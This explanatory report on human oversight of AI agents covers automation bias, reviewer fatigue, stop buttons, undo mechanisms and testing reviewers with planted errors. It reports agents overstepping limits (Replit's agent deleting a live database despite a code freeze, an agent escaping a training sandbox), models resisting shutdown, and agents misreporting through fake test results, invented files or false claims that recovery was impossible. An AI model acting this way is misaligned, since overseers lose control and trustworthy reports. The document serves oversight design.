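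Wrong suggestions from an AI can mislead even experienced reviewers. In 2023, Dratsch and colleagues had 27 radiologists read 50 mammograms with suggestions that supposedly came from a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were correct, which gave the radiologists a reason to trust the product, but 12 of the other 40 were wrong. Sánchez reports that inexperienced radiologists rated 79.7% of mammograms correctly when the suggestion was right and 19.8% when it was wrong. For very experienced radiologists, the figures were 82.3% and 45.5%. A real product would be wrong much less often, so the experiment doesn't show how often radiologists are misled in practice. A review of other medical studies, *Factors influencing the effectiveness of artificial intelligence-assisted decision-making in medicine*, also found that experts were less likely to follow wrong advice.

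Reviewers can miss things because the AI has not flagged them. Sánchez describes a 2026 eye-tracking study of ten British breast-screening readers. On cancers that the AI had missed, the readers' median sensitivity was 71% when they worked alone and 39% when they worked with the AI. This gives the clinic reason to worry about the parts of a draft that the screen doesn't highlight.

### Whether the bias is specific to machines

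In a reply to the trial of AI-trained physicians, Zwaan, Rodman and Shimizu argued that it shows the effect of wrong information, not a bias specific to machines. If they are right, a physician who got the same wrong diagnosis from a colleague might do just as badly.

Researchers could separate the two explanations by giving people the same wrong advice but telling some that it came from software and others that it came from a colleague. If people follow it more when they think it came from software, they have a bias towards machines. Adding a group that gets no advice would show how much harm the wrong advice does, whatever its source.

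Gaube, Suresh and colleagues (2021), in *Do as AI say*, ran most of this test before ChatGPT existed. They showed 265 physicians eight chest X-rays with diagnostic advice, which was wrong for two of the eight. Human experts wrote all the advice, but some physicians were told it came from an AI system and others that it came from an experienced radiologist. Wrong advice made diagnoses much less accurate, and the label made no significant difference. Radiologists rated the advice lower when they thought it came from AI, but they relied on it just as much. About 28% of the radiologists and 42% of the other physicians misdiagnosed both cases that came with wrong advice.

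This supports Zwaan, Rodman and Shimizu, although a short note beside an X-ray may influence people differently from a chatbot's fluent answer. The label may also matter in other conditions. In *Non-task expert physicians benefit from correct explainable AI advice when reviewing X-rays*, a later experiment that used only correct advice, physicians were most accurate when the advice came with marks on the X-ray and an AI label.

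If people tend to follow any advice they see, reminding the nurse that a machine wrote the draft won't protect her much. It may matter more whether she sees the draft before or after forming her own view. Gaube and colleagues note that physicians typically look at a case themselves before asking a colleague, whereas software can give its answer before they have formed a view.

### Deciding before seeing the AI's answer

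A reviewer who forms a view before seeing the AI's answer can compare the two, which makes a conflict easier to notice. If she sees the AI's answer first, it can anchor her judgement, and she may look mainly for evidence that fits that answer.

*Independent judgment before viewing generative AI recommendations reduces susceptibility to misleading advice* (Yan, 2026) reports an experiment with trainee teachers at a Chinese university. They read 12 classroom scenarios and chose a teaching plan and a reason for each. One group of 80 chose before seeing an AI recommendation and could then revise their answers, while another 80 saw the recommendation first. Half of the recommendations were misleading. On those, the odds of a fully correct answer were 1.9 times as high for the group that judged first (95% interval 1.4 to 2.6). For example, if 40% of the other group's answers were fully correct,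 56% of this group's would be.

When the recommendation was good, judging first may have slightly reduced accuracy. The odds of a correct answer were 0.82 times as high as in the other group, but the interval of 0.60 to 1.13 is also consistent with no effect. If 80% of the other group's answers were right, the estimate for those who judged first would be about 77%, with a range from 71% to 82%. One possible reason is that people are reluctant to give up a wrong answer once they have committed to it.

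The value of judging first therefore depends on how often the AI is wrong. In these examples, judging first adds 16 correct answers for every 100 misleading recommendations and loses about three for every 100 good ones. This is a clear gain if half of the recommendations are misleading. If only one in 100 is misleading, the loss outweighs the gain, assuming the loss is real and the AI's errors are no more harmful than the reviewer's own.

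A trial with a more reliable AI fits this pattern. In *From tool to teammate in a randomized controlled trial*, Everett, Bunning and colleagues gave 70 clinicians up to six written cases and a customised version of GPT-4. Clinicians who decided first scored 75% before they saw the AI's answer and 82% after it. Those who saw the AI's answer first scored 85%, which wasn't significantly higher than 82%. But on the final diagnosis and next steps, this group scored 8.9 points higher (95% interval 1.1 to 16). The researchers planted no errors and the AI scored 87% alone, so the trial mostly measured how well clinicians used good advice.

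The AI also seemed to anchor on the clinicians. In a sample of 58 cases, its answer included all three of the clinician's initial diagnoses 48% of the time when the clinician had answered first, and 3% of the time otherwise. A system that asks reviewers to decide first should therefore hide their answers from the model until it has given its own.

If the clinic's nurse wrote a full reply before seeing each draft, the drafts would save no time. She could read the patient's message and, before opening the draft, note in a few words what the reply has to cover. For the patient who missed her warfarin, the note might be "don't double, check antibiotic, dose changed Monday". A draft that ignored the antibiotic would then stand out. At 15 seconds a note, this would add seven and a half minutes to 30 full checks. These experiments tested complete answers, not short notes, so the clinic would have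 to test whether notes work as well.

Difficult messages may be quicker to answer without an AI draft. Dartmouth's *AI Mistakes Can Cost Doctors Time When Writing to Patients* (2026) reports that physicians may take longer to edit an AI draft than to write the reply themselves.

### Pauses and questions

A cognitive forcing function is a step that makes people think before they continue, such as a delay, a question, or a requirement to decide first. It is meant to interrupt people's tendency to accept routine suggestions quickly and without much analysis.

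The evidence for forcing functions is mixed. According to *AI Watchdog* (2026), they reduce automation bias more reliably than explanations do in one-off decisions. But in an experiment where 373 participants judged the risk of violence by psychiatric patients, three forcing functions failed, particularly with participants who don't enjoy effortful thinking. *Who Does What?* (2026) cites work in which forcing functions may have made automation bias worse.

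The type of question seems to matter. In *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans*, Ghosh, Sarkar and colleagues (2026) had 214 people complete writing tasks with an AI that produced a plan and a draft. Before reviewing the draft, some participants answered questions about the plan's assumptions, some considered what would happen if a step in the plan changed, some did both, and some did neither. Asking about assumptions reduced overreliance the most and didn't increase mental effort. Doing both may not have helped, and may even have been harmful. Participants thought the what-if questions were more helpful, so an organisation shouldn't choose its questions by asking reviewers which ones they like.

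If a question appears on every request, employees will probably start to click through it without thinking, and they can sit through a forced wait without reviewing anything. The invoice agent's approval screen should therefore ask questions rarely, and the answers should depend on the case, unlike the answer to "Are you sure?" For a first payment to a new supplier, the screen could ask the employee to type the last four digits of the account number from the signed contract, which she can do only by opening the contract. Mitchell and colleagues suggest asking what assumption an approval rests on, which fits the result of Ghosh and colleagues, but a busy employee could still answer "none".

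### Confidence labels from other models

A label can instead direct the reviewer's effort to the cases most likely to be wrong. Qazi, Ali and colleagues (2026) tested this in a second trial, *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*. They gave 72 AI-trained physicians six cases with recommendations from ChatGPT-5.1, and three of the recommendations contained deliberate errors. One group saw only the recommendations, while the other also saw ChatGPT's accuracy on standard medical tests, and a percentage and coloured signal for each recommendation.

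According to the trial's registration by Lahore University of Management Sciences, the signal was based on three models' ratings of their confidence in the recommendation. The signal was red if the average rating was below ChatGPT's usual accuracy, green if all three ratings were 100%, and orange in between. The physicians who saw the signals scored 7.6 points higher (95% interval 1.4 to 13.9), so the true benefit could be very small or quite large.

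The trial can't separate the effect of the coloured signals from that of the general accuracy figure, but other evidence suggests that a general warning does little by itself. In an experiment from *Warning people about the risk of AI error*, participants classified samples of dark and light cells with a simulated AI that gave wrong advice about one type of sample. People working alone misclassified 4% of the samples of that type. People using the AI misclassified 35% if they hadn't been warned about its errors and 32% if they had. The warning seemed to help more in a later phase, when the rates were 24% without it and 15% with it.

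Deliberate errors may be easier for other models to spot than the mistakes a model makes naturally. Different models often make the same mistakes, as Kaddour and colleagues found with coding tasks, so a mistake that all three raters share could get a green signal. A reviewer who has learned to rely on the colours would then have less reason to look closely.

This is another reason for the clinic's screen to highlight disagreements between models but show nothing when they agree.

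### Workload, rotation and practice without AI

None of these prompts will help much if the reviewer is exhausted. Testers in Anthropic's experiment stopped fewer dangerous commands as a session went on, so the number of requests affects safety.

Review requests that serve no purpose are the easiest to remove. *Utilization of Generative AI-drafted Responses for Managing Patient-Provider Communication* (2025) found that 75 healthcare professionals in New York used only 19.4% of the AI drafts. The system gave staff more to review by drafting a response to every message, including the 80% that never received a reply. A clinic with the same problem could have software decide whether a message needs a reply before drafting one.

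For the requests that remain, Mitchell and colleagues propose enforced breaks, shifts, and rotation between tasks or between AI-assisted and unassisted work. They draw on research on fatigue and automation, not on trials with people who review AI agents. These measures have a clear advantage over questions and warnings because they don't depend on a tired person noticing that she is tired. The clinic could split its 30 full checks into three blocks of ten and give each block to a different nurse. But rotation adds reading when a nurse takes over halfway through a patient's exchange, because she has to read what came before.

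Reviewers also lose attention when the work seems pointless. In workshops described in *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI* (Faas, Kerstan and colleagues, 2025), small groups of psychologists and computer scientists had 20 minutes to check an AI's marking of 82 test answers, or less than 15 seconds each. Many tried to check everything, and found this frustrating and ineffective. They had a better experience when they focused on borderline cases or on the kinds of answer that the AI tended to mark too generously. Workshops can't show that this focus catches more errors, but the participants' experience is a good reason to tell reviewers where the system usually fails and let them spend their time there.

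A rested reviewer may still lose the skill she needs to check the AI. In his review of AI in diagnosis, Sánchez found only one direct study of this among physicians. It covered 19 experienced doctors who performed colonoscopies at four Polish centres that introduced software to point out possible growths. The researchers looked only at the 1,443 colonoscopies done without the software. Doctors found at least one adenoma, a growth that can become cancerous, in 28.4% of those done in the three months before the centres introduced the software and 22.4% of those done in the three months after.

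The fall of six points (95% interval 1.6 to 10.5) is worrying, but the study wasn't randomised. The patients may have differed between the two periods, and three months is too short to show whether a loss of skill lasts. The doctors might also have kept their skill but taken less care without the software.

The obvious remedy is regular practice without AI, which Mitchell and colleagues recommend, but nobody knows how much is enough. Writing ten replies a week from scratch, at six minutes each, would take each of the clinic's nurses an hour. The ten should include replies to difficult messages about medicines, since practising on appointment requests wouldn't help a nurse spot a dangerous dose.

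### How overseeing AI could make oversight worse

Mitchell and colleagues argue that "oversight degrades the overseer" through a feedback loop that connects fatigue and lost skill. People who rely on agents think less about the underlying work, become worse at judging it, and then approve plans because the plans read well. Developers use approvals and other user behaviour to train and evaluate their systems, so training on careless approvals rewards whatever a tired person is likely to accept, such as a confident summary that is easy to skim. These summaries make the next reviewer even less likely to look closely.

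All of this can happen without developers intending it. If employees approve short, confident payment summaries more often late in the afternoon, and a developer counts each approval as a success, training will favour such summaries even if they leave out a changed account number.

Mitchell and colleagues call this loop "potential", and the evidence for its links varies.

| Link in the argument | Evidence |
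|---|---|
| Using AI weakens people's own skill. | Some: the colonoscopy study, early research on thinking and writing with AI, and users' own reports |
| Tired or less skilled reviewers approve more bad outputs. | Good for long sessions, from Anthropic's experiment; mostly inference for lost skill |
| Developers train or evaluate systems on users' approval. | Good: this is common practice |
| Training on careless approvals produces outputs that discourage checking. | Indirect: people tend to prefer and trust models that agree with them |
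| Those outputs make reviewers worse still. | Not shown for agents |

The first link is also less direct than it looks, because the Polish doctors used AI while doing the procedure themselves, not while approving an agent's work. Approving might weaken the reviewer's skills more because the reviewer does less, but the study can't show that.

Mitchell and colleagues also raise the possibility that an agent could learn which failures its reviewer is unlikely to notice. They cite research in which agents hid their failures, for example by making up files. This research shows that agents can conceal problems, but not that they have learned to choose moments when a particular reviewer is tired.

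They answer several objections, including that the effects are modest and people will adapt. They reply that agents are changing faster than researchers can study the people who use them. That is a reason for caution, but it doesn't show that the effects are large.

Another objection is that better tools, such as clearer explanations and logs, will solve the problem. Mitchell and colleagues partly agree, but reply that a person needs attention and skill to use an explanation, and that no screen can remove the fatigue that follows hours of approvals. They seem to be right, because volunteers approved about a quarter of unsafe requests even with the best screen Hossain and colleagues tested.

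A third objection is that better-aligned systems won't need much oversight. Mitchell and colleagues respond that nobody has demonstrated such systems, and that training on people's preferences won't reliably produce them if people prefer fluent, agreeable answers to ones that make them think. They also note that developers increasingly train models on feedback from other models. This probably weakens the loop they describe, because fewer approvals from tired reviewers reach the training data, but it also removes a source of human correction.

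A company can break the loop at the training stage without waiting for better evidence. It should count an approval as proof that the agent did well only if someone has separately checked a sample of approved outputs, and it should keep unchecked approvals out of its training data.

### Incentives and blame

A reviewer who gains from approving an output isn't independent, even if she is alert. Mitchell and colleagues recommend choosing a reviewer who doesn't benefit from the output, and removing targets that reward volume. In the office, the manager who ordered the chairs shouldn't approve the payment for them. A company with three employees may not be able to separate these roles completely, but its outside bookkeeper could approve the largest payments.

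Rewards for accuracy may help too, as they did in the maze experiments by Vasconcelos and colleagues. Accuracy is harder to reward in an office, where bad approvals often go unnoticed. A bonus for refusals would encourage the employee to refuse good payments.

Organisations often rely on blame instead. The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish uses the term "moral crumple zone" for a person who takes the blame when an automated system fails, despite having had little real control over it. The person closest to the accident protects the system and the organisations behind it, as a car's crumple zone protects the people inside. One of Elish's examples is the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant. Early accounts blamed the operators, although an indicator light had led them to think a valve was closed when it was stuck open.

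The clinic's nurse could easily end up in this position. Suppose she has 20 seconds to review each draft, the screen doesn't show that a patient's dose has changed, and she sends a dangerous reply. The log shows that she clicked "Send", but it may contain nothing about the manager who set the pace or the supplier who designed the screen.

Sánchez notes that clinicians may be liable for misdiagnosis if they follow a wrong AI recommendation, and for ignoring available information if they reject a correct one. An opinion article he cites reported in September 2026 that the body handling negligence claims for England's National Health Service had received its first claims in which AI was a possible factor. The article advises doctors to record why they accepted or rejected a recommendation, and to give a better reason than that the system produced it.

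Blaming a reviewer can't make her notice a dose change that the screen doesn't show, and it could lead her to refuse anything unusual, which would delay patients' treatment. Some managers may reply that reviewers will be careless unless they can be blamed. They are partly right, since a reviewer who had the time, information and authority to stop an error and didn't bother to read the draft deserves some of the blame.

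The clinic should therefore record each decision along with how many drafts the nurse had already checked that day, how long she had, and exactly what the screen showed her. The clinic should also name the manager who sets the number of drafts per shift, so that if the nurse reports that she can't check them properly, that manager has to either reduce the number or take responsibility for the errors she misses.

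## Stopping, taking over and undoing

Even an alert reviewer will miss some bad actions, and others never reach a reviewer because the company lets the agent take them by itself. Once the agent has started something it shouldn't, the employee can stop it, take over the work herself, or reverse what it has done. She may need to do all three: if the agent starts writing to the wrong suppliers, she has to stop it, send the day's urgent letters herself, and repair the damage from the letters already sent.

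### How much time a person has

A stop prevents harm only if it takes effect before the harm does:

**time to detect + time to decide + time to stop < time until the harm**

Suppose a fault makes the office agent send suppliers 20 wrong emails a minute while the employee watches the log. She needs 60 seconds to notice the fault, 20 to decide what to do and 10 to stop the agent. The agent sends 30 emails in those 90 seconds. An instant stop button would prevent only about three of them, because noticing the fault takes most of that time. She can't prevent the first email, because it is sent before she could know about it.

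The company could instead hold every email in a queue for two minutes before sending it. When the employee stops the agent after 90 seconds, all 30 emails are still in the queue, with 30 seconds left before the first is sent. The stop must freeze the queue as well as the agent, or the emails will still go out. The table shows how many wrong emails go out with the queue, with the cap of 20 emails an hour suggested earlier, and with both.

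| Time until the stop takes effect | No protection | Two-minute queue | Hourly cap | Queue and cap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90 seconds | 30 | 0 | 20 | 0 |
| 150 seconds | 50 | 10 | 20 | 10 |
| 45 minutes | 900 | 860 | 20 | 20 |

The queue works well while she is watching, but when she is at lunch it hardly helps and the cap is much more useful. Using both causes little inconvenience, because a supplier rarely minds getting an email two minutes late.

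Faster detection doesn't help much if people then take hours to act. *OpenAI took 2.5 hours to stop an AI agent that got online* (Stan, 2026) describes an agent that reached the internet from a closed training environment on 20 September. An alert fired about 12 minutes after the agent's first successful query to an outside chatbot, and a staff member acknowledged it three minutes later. The training run should have stopped automatically, but it didn't. Staff ended it by hand about two and a half hours after the alert, so instant detection would have saved about 12 minutes out of more than 160.

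Earlier that month, The Next Web (2026) had reported that OpenAI's procedure for such alerts required responders to pause the activity if they couldn't establish within 30 minutes that the alert was false. The rule is sensible because it requires a pause when responders are in doubt. But the stop on 20 September took five times as long. Software could enforce the deadline by pausing the job after 30 minutes unless a responder had cleared the alert.

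### Stopping from outside the model

Typing "stop" only gives the model another instruction, which it may not receive until the current step finishes. Two such messages failed to stop Yue's agent from deleting her email. In tests, some models have interfered with attempts to shut them down. A reliable stop therefore has to act on something the model doesn't control, such as the program that runs it or the accounts it uses.

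OpenAI built a stop of this kind for its own research. *Control Room* describes a central system connected to every job in which a research model produces output, including training and evaluation. Once someone decides to stop or pause a job, the system halts the model's output within 35 seconds. If the system goes down, model output stops too.

日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (2026), a Japanese news report on OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, gives more detail on the stop. It acts on the infrastructure that runs the models, so it works even if a researcher has written a program without a stop function. The stop is delayed because the system checks whether a job still has permission to run and briefly stores the answer. OpenAI is trying to eliminate the delay.

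The 35 seconds start only when somebody has decided to intervene, so Control Room can't shorten the time people take to decide. At the office agent's rate, another 11 or 12 emails would go out in those 35 seconds. Stopping a model's output also may not stop actions the agent has already started. A script it started a minute ago may keep deleting files, and the bank may keep processing a transfer.

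The office's stop button should therefore make the control program refuse all new tool calls, freeze the queues and suspend the agent's accounts, including any that its sub-agents and scheduled jobs use. The employee should be able to press the button without asking a manager. Stan reports doubts that a switch is enough to shut down an advanced model, because large models run across many data centres and the developer may not control all of them. But the company doesn't need to shut down the model on the supplier's servers, as long as it can cut the agent off from the company's mail and bank accounts.

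A pause lets the run continue later, while a stop ends it. Because a pause causes little disruption, the employee should use it whenever she is unsure. Either can interrupt the agent partway through an action. If the agent is making a payment, the program should complete or cancel it and then block further payments. If the current action is causing the harm, as in a mass deletion, the program should cut it off immediately and leave repairs for later.

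The company also has to decide when the agent may start again, because the same fault is likely to recur if nothing has changed. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* describes a model trained for long tasks that failed during limited internal use in ways OpenAI's earlier tests hadn't covered. OpenAI paused access for every user of the model. Before restoring limited access, it built new tests from those failures, improved the model's training, added monitoring of whole runs, and gave users more visibility and control. A small company can't retrain its agent, but it can require somebody to identify the cause and block it before the agent resumes.

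### Taking over by hand

Stopping the agent leaves its work unfinished. To take over, the employee needs her own access to the bank and the mail system, an accurate account of what the agent has done, and enough time to do the rest. A company can easily forget to give her that access if she only ever uses the agent's screen.

Finding out what the agent has done is usually harder. Suppose she stops it at 11:00, when it has paid 23 of the day's 50 invoices. She has to work out which 23, whether a 24th payment was under way, and what the agent has promised suppliers by email. If she had processed the invoices herself, she would know most of this. Like Bainbridge's plant operators in an emergency, she has to take over before she has had time to catch up, and she may have spent the morning on something else.

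If she needs 30 minutes to read the log and six minutes for each of the 27 remaining invoices, she will finish at 14:12. That is in time if the bank's deadline for same-day payments is 15:00. If the agent had failed at 13:00 with the same number left, she would finish at 16:12, so she would have to pay the invoices due that day first. She would take even longer if she had lost some of her skill.

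The clinic would have more trouble taking over, because writing all 400 replies from scratch, at six minutes each, takes 40 hours of staff time. Even if it had enough staff to review every draft for three minutes, those 20 hours would cover only half the replies. It should therefore decide in advance which messages to answer first, such as those that mention symptoms or medicines, and tell the other patients to expect a delay.

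An employee who takes over from an agent should work from the control program's log, not from the agent's own account of what it did. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (Zhong, Liao and colleagues, 2026) analysed 290 public reports of AI agents misusing their access to files. In 68% of the cases where the agent's reaction was known, it carried on as if nothing had gone wrong. In another 11%, it gave a false account, such as fake test results or invented recovery steps.

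Even with a good log, half-finished work, particularly code, can take longer to understand than to redo. The person may then do better to go back to the last state she understood and continue from there, if the company has kept a copy.

### Four ways to undo

A snapshot is a saved copy of files or data at one moment. The company can restore it for as long as it keeps the copy, provided the agent can't delete it. But restoring the 9:00 snapshot at 11:00 erases whatever colleagues entered in between, so it is better to take separate snapshots of the data the agent works on. Restoring a snapshot changes only the company's own records. If the agent paid an invoice at 10:00 and the company restores its accounts from 9:00, the invoice will look unpaid and the agent may pay it again.

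Drafts and staging areas keep a change out of the real system until somebody accepts it. A draft holds one item, such as a reply to a patient, while a staging area can hold a set of changes, such as a day's payments. To undo the change, the person discards it, and she can take as long as she likes because the change hasn't taken effect.

Delayed sending, as in the two-minute queue, gives weaker protection than a draft. The email goes out unless someone intervenes, so the employee is on the loop rather than in the loop.

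Once an action has taken effect outside the company, often the only remedy is a compensating action, a new action that offsets the first. If the agent pays an invoice twice, the company can ask for a refund, but that may take days and depends on the supplier's cooperation. Compensating actions can also go wrong, so any refund the agent makes to a customer should need the same approval as a payment.

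### The Replit database

In July 2025, Jason Lemkin, the founder of SaaStr, a community for software businesses, was building an application with Replit's coding agent. He had declared a code freeze, meaning the agent should change nothing, but it deleted the application's live database, which held records on more than 1,200 executives and about as many companies. According to Lemkin's posts at the time, the agent then told him the database could not be rolled back. He tried anyway, and the rollback recovered the data.

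Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, apologised and promised to separate development databases from live ones automatically and to add a mode where users could plan with the agent without letting it change code. The separation matters more, because it gives the agent a copy to work on, making the development database a kind of staging area. The freeze had failed because it was only an instruction. Lemkin got the data back because Replit had kept an earlier version and he didn't accept the agent's statement that he couldn't use it.

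### A file system that keeps changes reversible

In Zhong and colleagues' study, 40% of the cases where the researchers could tell whether recovery was possible involved permanent loss of some or all of the data. Another 29% took substantial effort to repair, and 31% were easy to repair.

Users' approvals played a part in 105 of the 290 reports. In 80 of them, approval was automatic, for example because the user had switched off all requests. In 31, the user got a request that didn't show what the command would do to the files. A command like "python3 setup.py" looks routine, but approving it runs whatever the script contains. The two figures add up to 111, so six reports must have involved both problems.

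These reports, which date from February 2024 to March 2026, can't show how often agents damage files. They come mostly from complaints on GitHub, a site where programmers share code and report faults, and 83 of them describe weaknesses with no demonstrated harm. They probably also make damage look easier to notice than it is. Users noticed the harm immediately in 83% of the cases where the timing was known, but someone who never notices a missing file won't report it. The 80 automatic approvals also don't show that asking the user would have prevented the damage, because many users might have approved an unclear command anyway.

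Programmers usually undo mistakes with Git, a program that records the history of a project's files. But Git tracks only selected files inside the project, and 42% of the cases of actual or demonstrated harm reached files outside the project. The agent can also delete Git's history, because that history is stored in an ordinary folder.

Zhong and colleagues built a different kind of protection, YoloFS, into the file system, the part of the operating system that reads and writes files. It works as follows:

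1. When the agent edits a file, YoloFS makes a copy and changes only that. When the agent deletes a file, YoloFS only marks it as absent. The agent sees the new version of everything, while the real files stay as they were.
2. After each command, YoloFS takes a snapshot and shows the agent which files the command changed. The agent can return to an earlier snapshot if it finds something unexpected.
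3. If the agent tries to open a sensitive file that no rule covers, YoloFS blocks the attempt and asks the user. The rules apply to files, so the agent can't get around them by wording a command differently.
4. At the end, the user sees a list of the files that the agent added, changed, deleted or renamed, and accepts or discards the changes. The agent can do neither.

The user therefore gets fewer requests, and the final one shows what actually happened to the files. In 11 test tasks with hidden harmful side effects, agents noticed and undid the damage in eight. In the other three, the changes seemed to fit the task, but they were still in the staging area, where the user could reject them. On 112 routine tasks, agents succeeded 99% of the time, the same rate as without YoloFS, and interrupted the user less.

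Eleven tasks are too few to show how often agents would catch their own mistakes in ordinary use. The last three cases also depend on the user noticing the problem in the final list. Still, a user who misses something in the list is no worse off than one who approved the command without knowing its effects. YoloFS protects only files, so the company would need other staging areas for its payments and email.

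### Effects that cannot be undone

YoloFS asks the user before the agent opens a sensitive file because restoring a snapshot can't take back information that someone has already read. Leaked secrets, such as passwords, accounted for 17% of the cases of actual or demonstrated harm in Zhong and colleagues' study. A company can replace a leaked password, which makes the old one useless. A clinic that sends a patient's diagnosis to the wrong person can ask that person to delete the message, but it can't restore the patient's privacy.

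Some physical and personal effects are just as final. A patient can't undo taking a double dose, and a supplier that turned down a contract because the agent had promised it an order can't get that contract back through a refund. Actions with such effects need approval beforehand, or a limit on what the agent can access. For example, the clinic could let the model open only the record of the patient whose message it is answering. A reply sent to the wrong address then couldn't reveal anything from other patients' records.

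## Testing whether the person's control works

An organisation can have a clear screen, rested reviewers and a working stop button and still not know how many harmful outputs get through. Oversight is effective only to the extent that it reduces harm, so the clinic has to measure what its nurses stop.

### Measuring the whole chain

A seriously wrong draft does no harm if it reaches a reviewer, she notices the error, and she stops the draft in time. The share stopped is therefore a product:

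**share stopped = share that reach a person × share she notices × share she then stops in time**

Suppose 2% of the clinic's 400 daily drafts, or eight a day, are seriously wrong. The clinic's rules and risk score send 90% of these to a nurse. She notices the error in 60% of the wrong drafts she gets, and stops 95% of those. The other 5% go out anyway, for example because a colleague sends the draft while she is asking a doctor about it. The clinic stops 0.9 × 0.6 × 0.95 = 51% of the wrong drafts, so about four of the eight reach patients.

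The clinic can also use the three shares to decide where to focus its effort. Of the 3.9 wrong drafts that get through, 0.8 never reach a nurse, she misses 2.9, and she acts too late on 0.2. If she noticed 80% instead of 60%, about 2.5 would get through. Sending her every wrong draft would only cut the number from 3.9 to 3.4, and could make her worse at noticing errors if she had many more drafts to read.

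The clinic could add an automatic check that catches 80% of wrong drafts. If its failures are independent of the nurses', it will miss 20% of the 3.9 wrong drafts that the nurses miss each day. About 0.8 a day would then get through, or nearly 200 seriously wrong replies in a year of 250 working days. If the check fails only on drafts that the nurses also miss, 1.6 a day will get through. Some overlap is likely, since people in Anthropic's test did worse on the commands that the classifier missed. The clinic should therefore test the nurses and the check together instead of multiplying their separate rates.

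*Handoff at Frontier AI Companies* (Pistillo, Mengesha and colleagues, 2026) proposes a similar measure for the companies that develop the most advanced AI: the share of planted flaws that get past both the automatic monitors and the human reviewers. Pistillo and colleagues know of no published test of the reviewers. At Anthropic, monitors flag roughly 100,000 transcripts of agents' work a week, and reviewers read about 50. Automatic filters help choose those 50, so they may well include the worst cases, but testing the reviewers alone couldn't show whether they do.

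### Separating skill from readiness to refuse

The catch rate alone doesn't show whether a reviewer is good at her job, because someone who refuses every draft catches every error. *Same Performance, Hidden Bias* (2026) points out that accuracy and agreement with the AI can also hide a change in how much evidence people want before they decide. In *Effective Human Oversight of AI-Based Systems*, Langer, Baum and Schlicker (2024) apply signal detection theory to this problem, which distinguishes between a person's ability to tell bad outputs from good ones and her willingness to refuse.

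We can assume that each draft makes the nurse suspicious to some degree. Wrong drafts usually make her more suspicious than good ones, but the two groups overlap. Her sensitivity, d′ ("d prime"), is the difference between the two groups' average suspicion, measured in standard deviations. Her criterion, c, is the level of suspicion at which she refuses a draft, measured from the midpoint between those averages. If d′ is zero, she can't tell the groups apart. The lower c is, the more readily she refuses.

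If H is the share of bad outputs she refuses and F is the share of good outputs she refuses, then

**d′ = z(H) − z(F)** and **c = −½ [z(H) + z(F)]**

The function z converts a share into standard deviations from the mean of a bell curve, so z(50%) is 0 and z(84%) is about 1. When volunteers in Hossain and colleagues' approval-screen experiment saw the short description, they refused 54 of 120 unsafe requests and 10 of 120 good ones, so d′ = z(54/120) − z(10/120) = −0.126 − (−1.383) = 1.26.

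| Screen | Unsafe requests refused | Good requests refused | d′ | c |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Short description | 54 of 120 | 10 of 120 | 1.26 | 0.75 |
| Exact details | 68 of 120 | 12 of 120 | 1.45 | 0.56 |
| Full log | 81 of 120 | 15 of 120 | 1.60 | 0.35 |
| Consequence screen | 91 of 120 | 17 of 120 | 1.77 | 0.19 |

Volunteers with the consequence screen were better at telling good requests from unsafe ones, but they were also readier to refuse. If the volunteers with the short description had refused as many good requests as those with the consequence screen, with the same d′ as before, they would have refused about 57% of the unsafe requests instead of 45%. So roughly 12 points of the 31-point improvement came from readiness to refuse, and the other 19 from better judgement.

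These figures are approximate because they pool the decisions of 20 people per screen, who differ in skill and caution. Even if every decision were independent, the 95% interval would be about zero to 1.1 for the rise in d′ and 0.3 to 0.8 for the fall in c. The evidence that people became more willing to refuse is therefore stronger than the evidence that they judged better.

Being readier to refuse isn't a fault if errors are costly. *Measuring the Human Contribution When AI Is Allowed* (2026) gives a formula for the best criterion. Counting only the costs of mistakes, the nurse should refuse when what she sees is at least β times as likely in a wrong draft as in a good one, where

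**β = (share good ÷ share wrong) × (cost of a wrongful refusal ÷ cost of a miss)**

If 2% of drafts are wrong, a wrongful refusal costs $40 and a miss costs $5,000, then β is 49 × 0.008 = 0.39. She should refuse a draft even if what bothers her is twice as common in good drafts as in wrong ones. If only one draft in 1,000 were wrong, β would be about 8, and she should refuse only if what bothers her is at least about eight times as common in wrong drafts as in good ones.

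People become more reluctant to report errors as errors become rarer, sometimes too reluctant. *The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect* (Caruso, Fox and colleagues, 2026) combined 62 comparisons from 29 publications on visual search, such as looking for weapons in X-rays. When targets were rare, people needed much more evidence before reporting one (*g* = −1.80, 95% interval −2.14 to −1.46), but their ability to distinguish targets from non-targets didn't reliably change (*g* = 0.13, interval −0.11 to 0.37). The smaller studies found larger increases in reluctance, so the average may overstate the effect. The result also may not apply to reading a letter, which differs from searching a picture.

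If reviewers of text behave similarly, a test in which half of the drafts are wrong will make them look better than they are at work. At the same level of skill (a d′ of 1.77), a reviewer catches 76% of bad requests if she refuses 14% of good ones, but only about 46% if she refuses 3% of good ones.

### Planting known errors

A clinic should check a random sample of its drafts, because no other method shows how often the model fails. But if 2% of drafts are wrong, a sample of 400 contains only about eight errors, which is too few to measure how well nurses catch them. To get enough errors, a tester can add known mistakes, called seeded errors, to the real drafts and record which ones the nurses catch.

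Airports test screeners with threat image projection, software that inserts pictures of guns, knives and bombs into X-rays of real bags. At many airports, screeners who catch too few of these pictures must retrain and pass a test before they resume screening, according to *How Realistic Is Threat Image Projection for X-ray Baggage Screening?* (Riz à Porta, Sterchi and Schwaninger, 2022). US clinical laboratories must likewise process samples whose contents only the testers know.

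The clinic should start with errors its model has made, then vary their type and severity. It could copy the design of *Auditing AI peer reviewers* (2026), which tests AI systems on scientific papers. The study plants 12 errors in each paper, one for each combination of four types and three levels of severity, and spreads them over three copies so that no copy contains suspiciously many. A fourth copy has no planted errors and shows how often the reviewer objects to sound work. The clinic's four types could be wrong doses, missed urgent symptoms, conflicts with the patient's record and unanswered questions.

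Omissions belong on that list. In *How Well Does AI Peer Review Work?*, Litvak (2026) planted 100 errors in ten psychology papers and gave the papers to several AI systems. The best system caught 71 errors, and all the systems together caught 93. The seven they all missed were omissions. A nurse may miss different errors than an AI system does, but a clinic that relies on both needs to know whether either would notice a missing warning.

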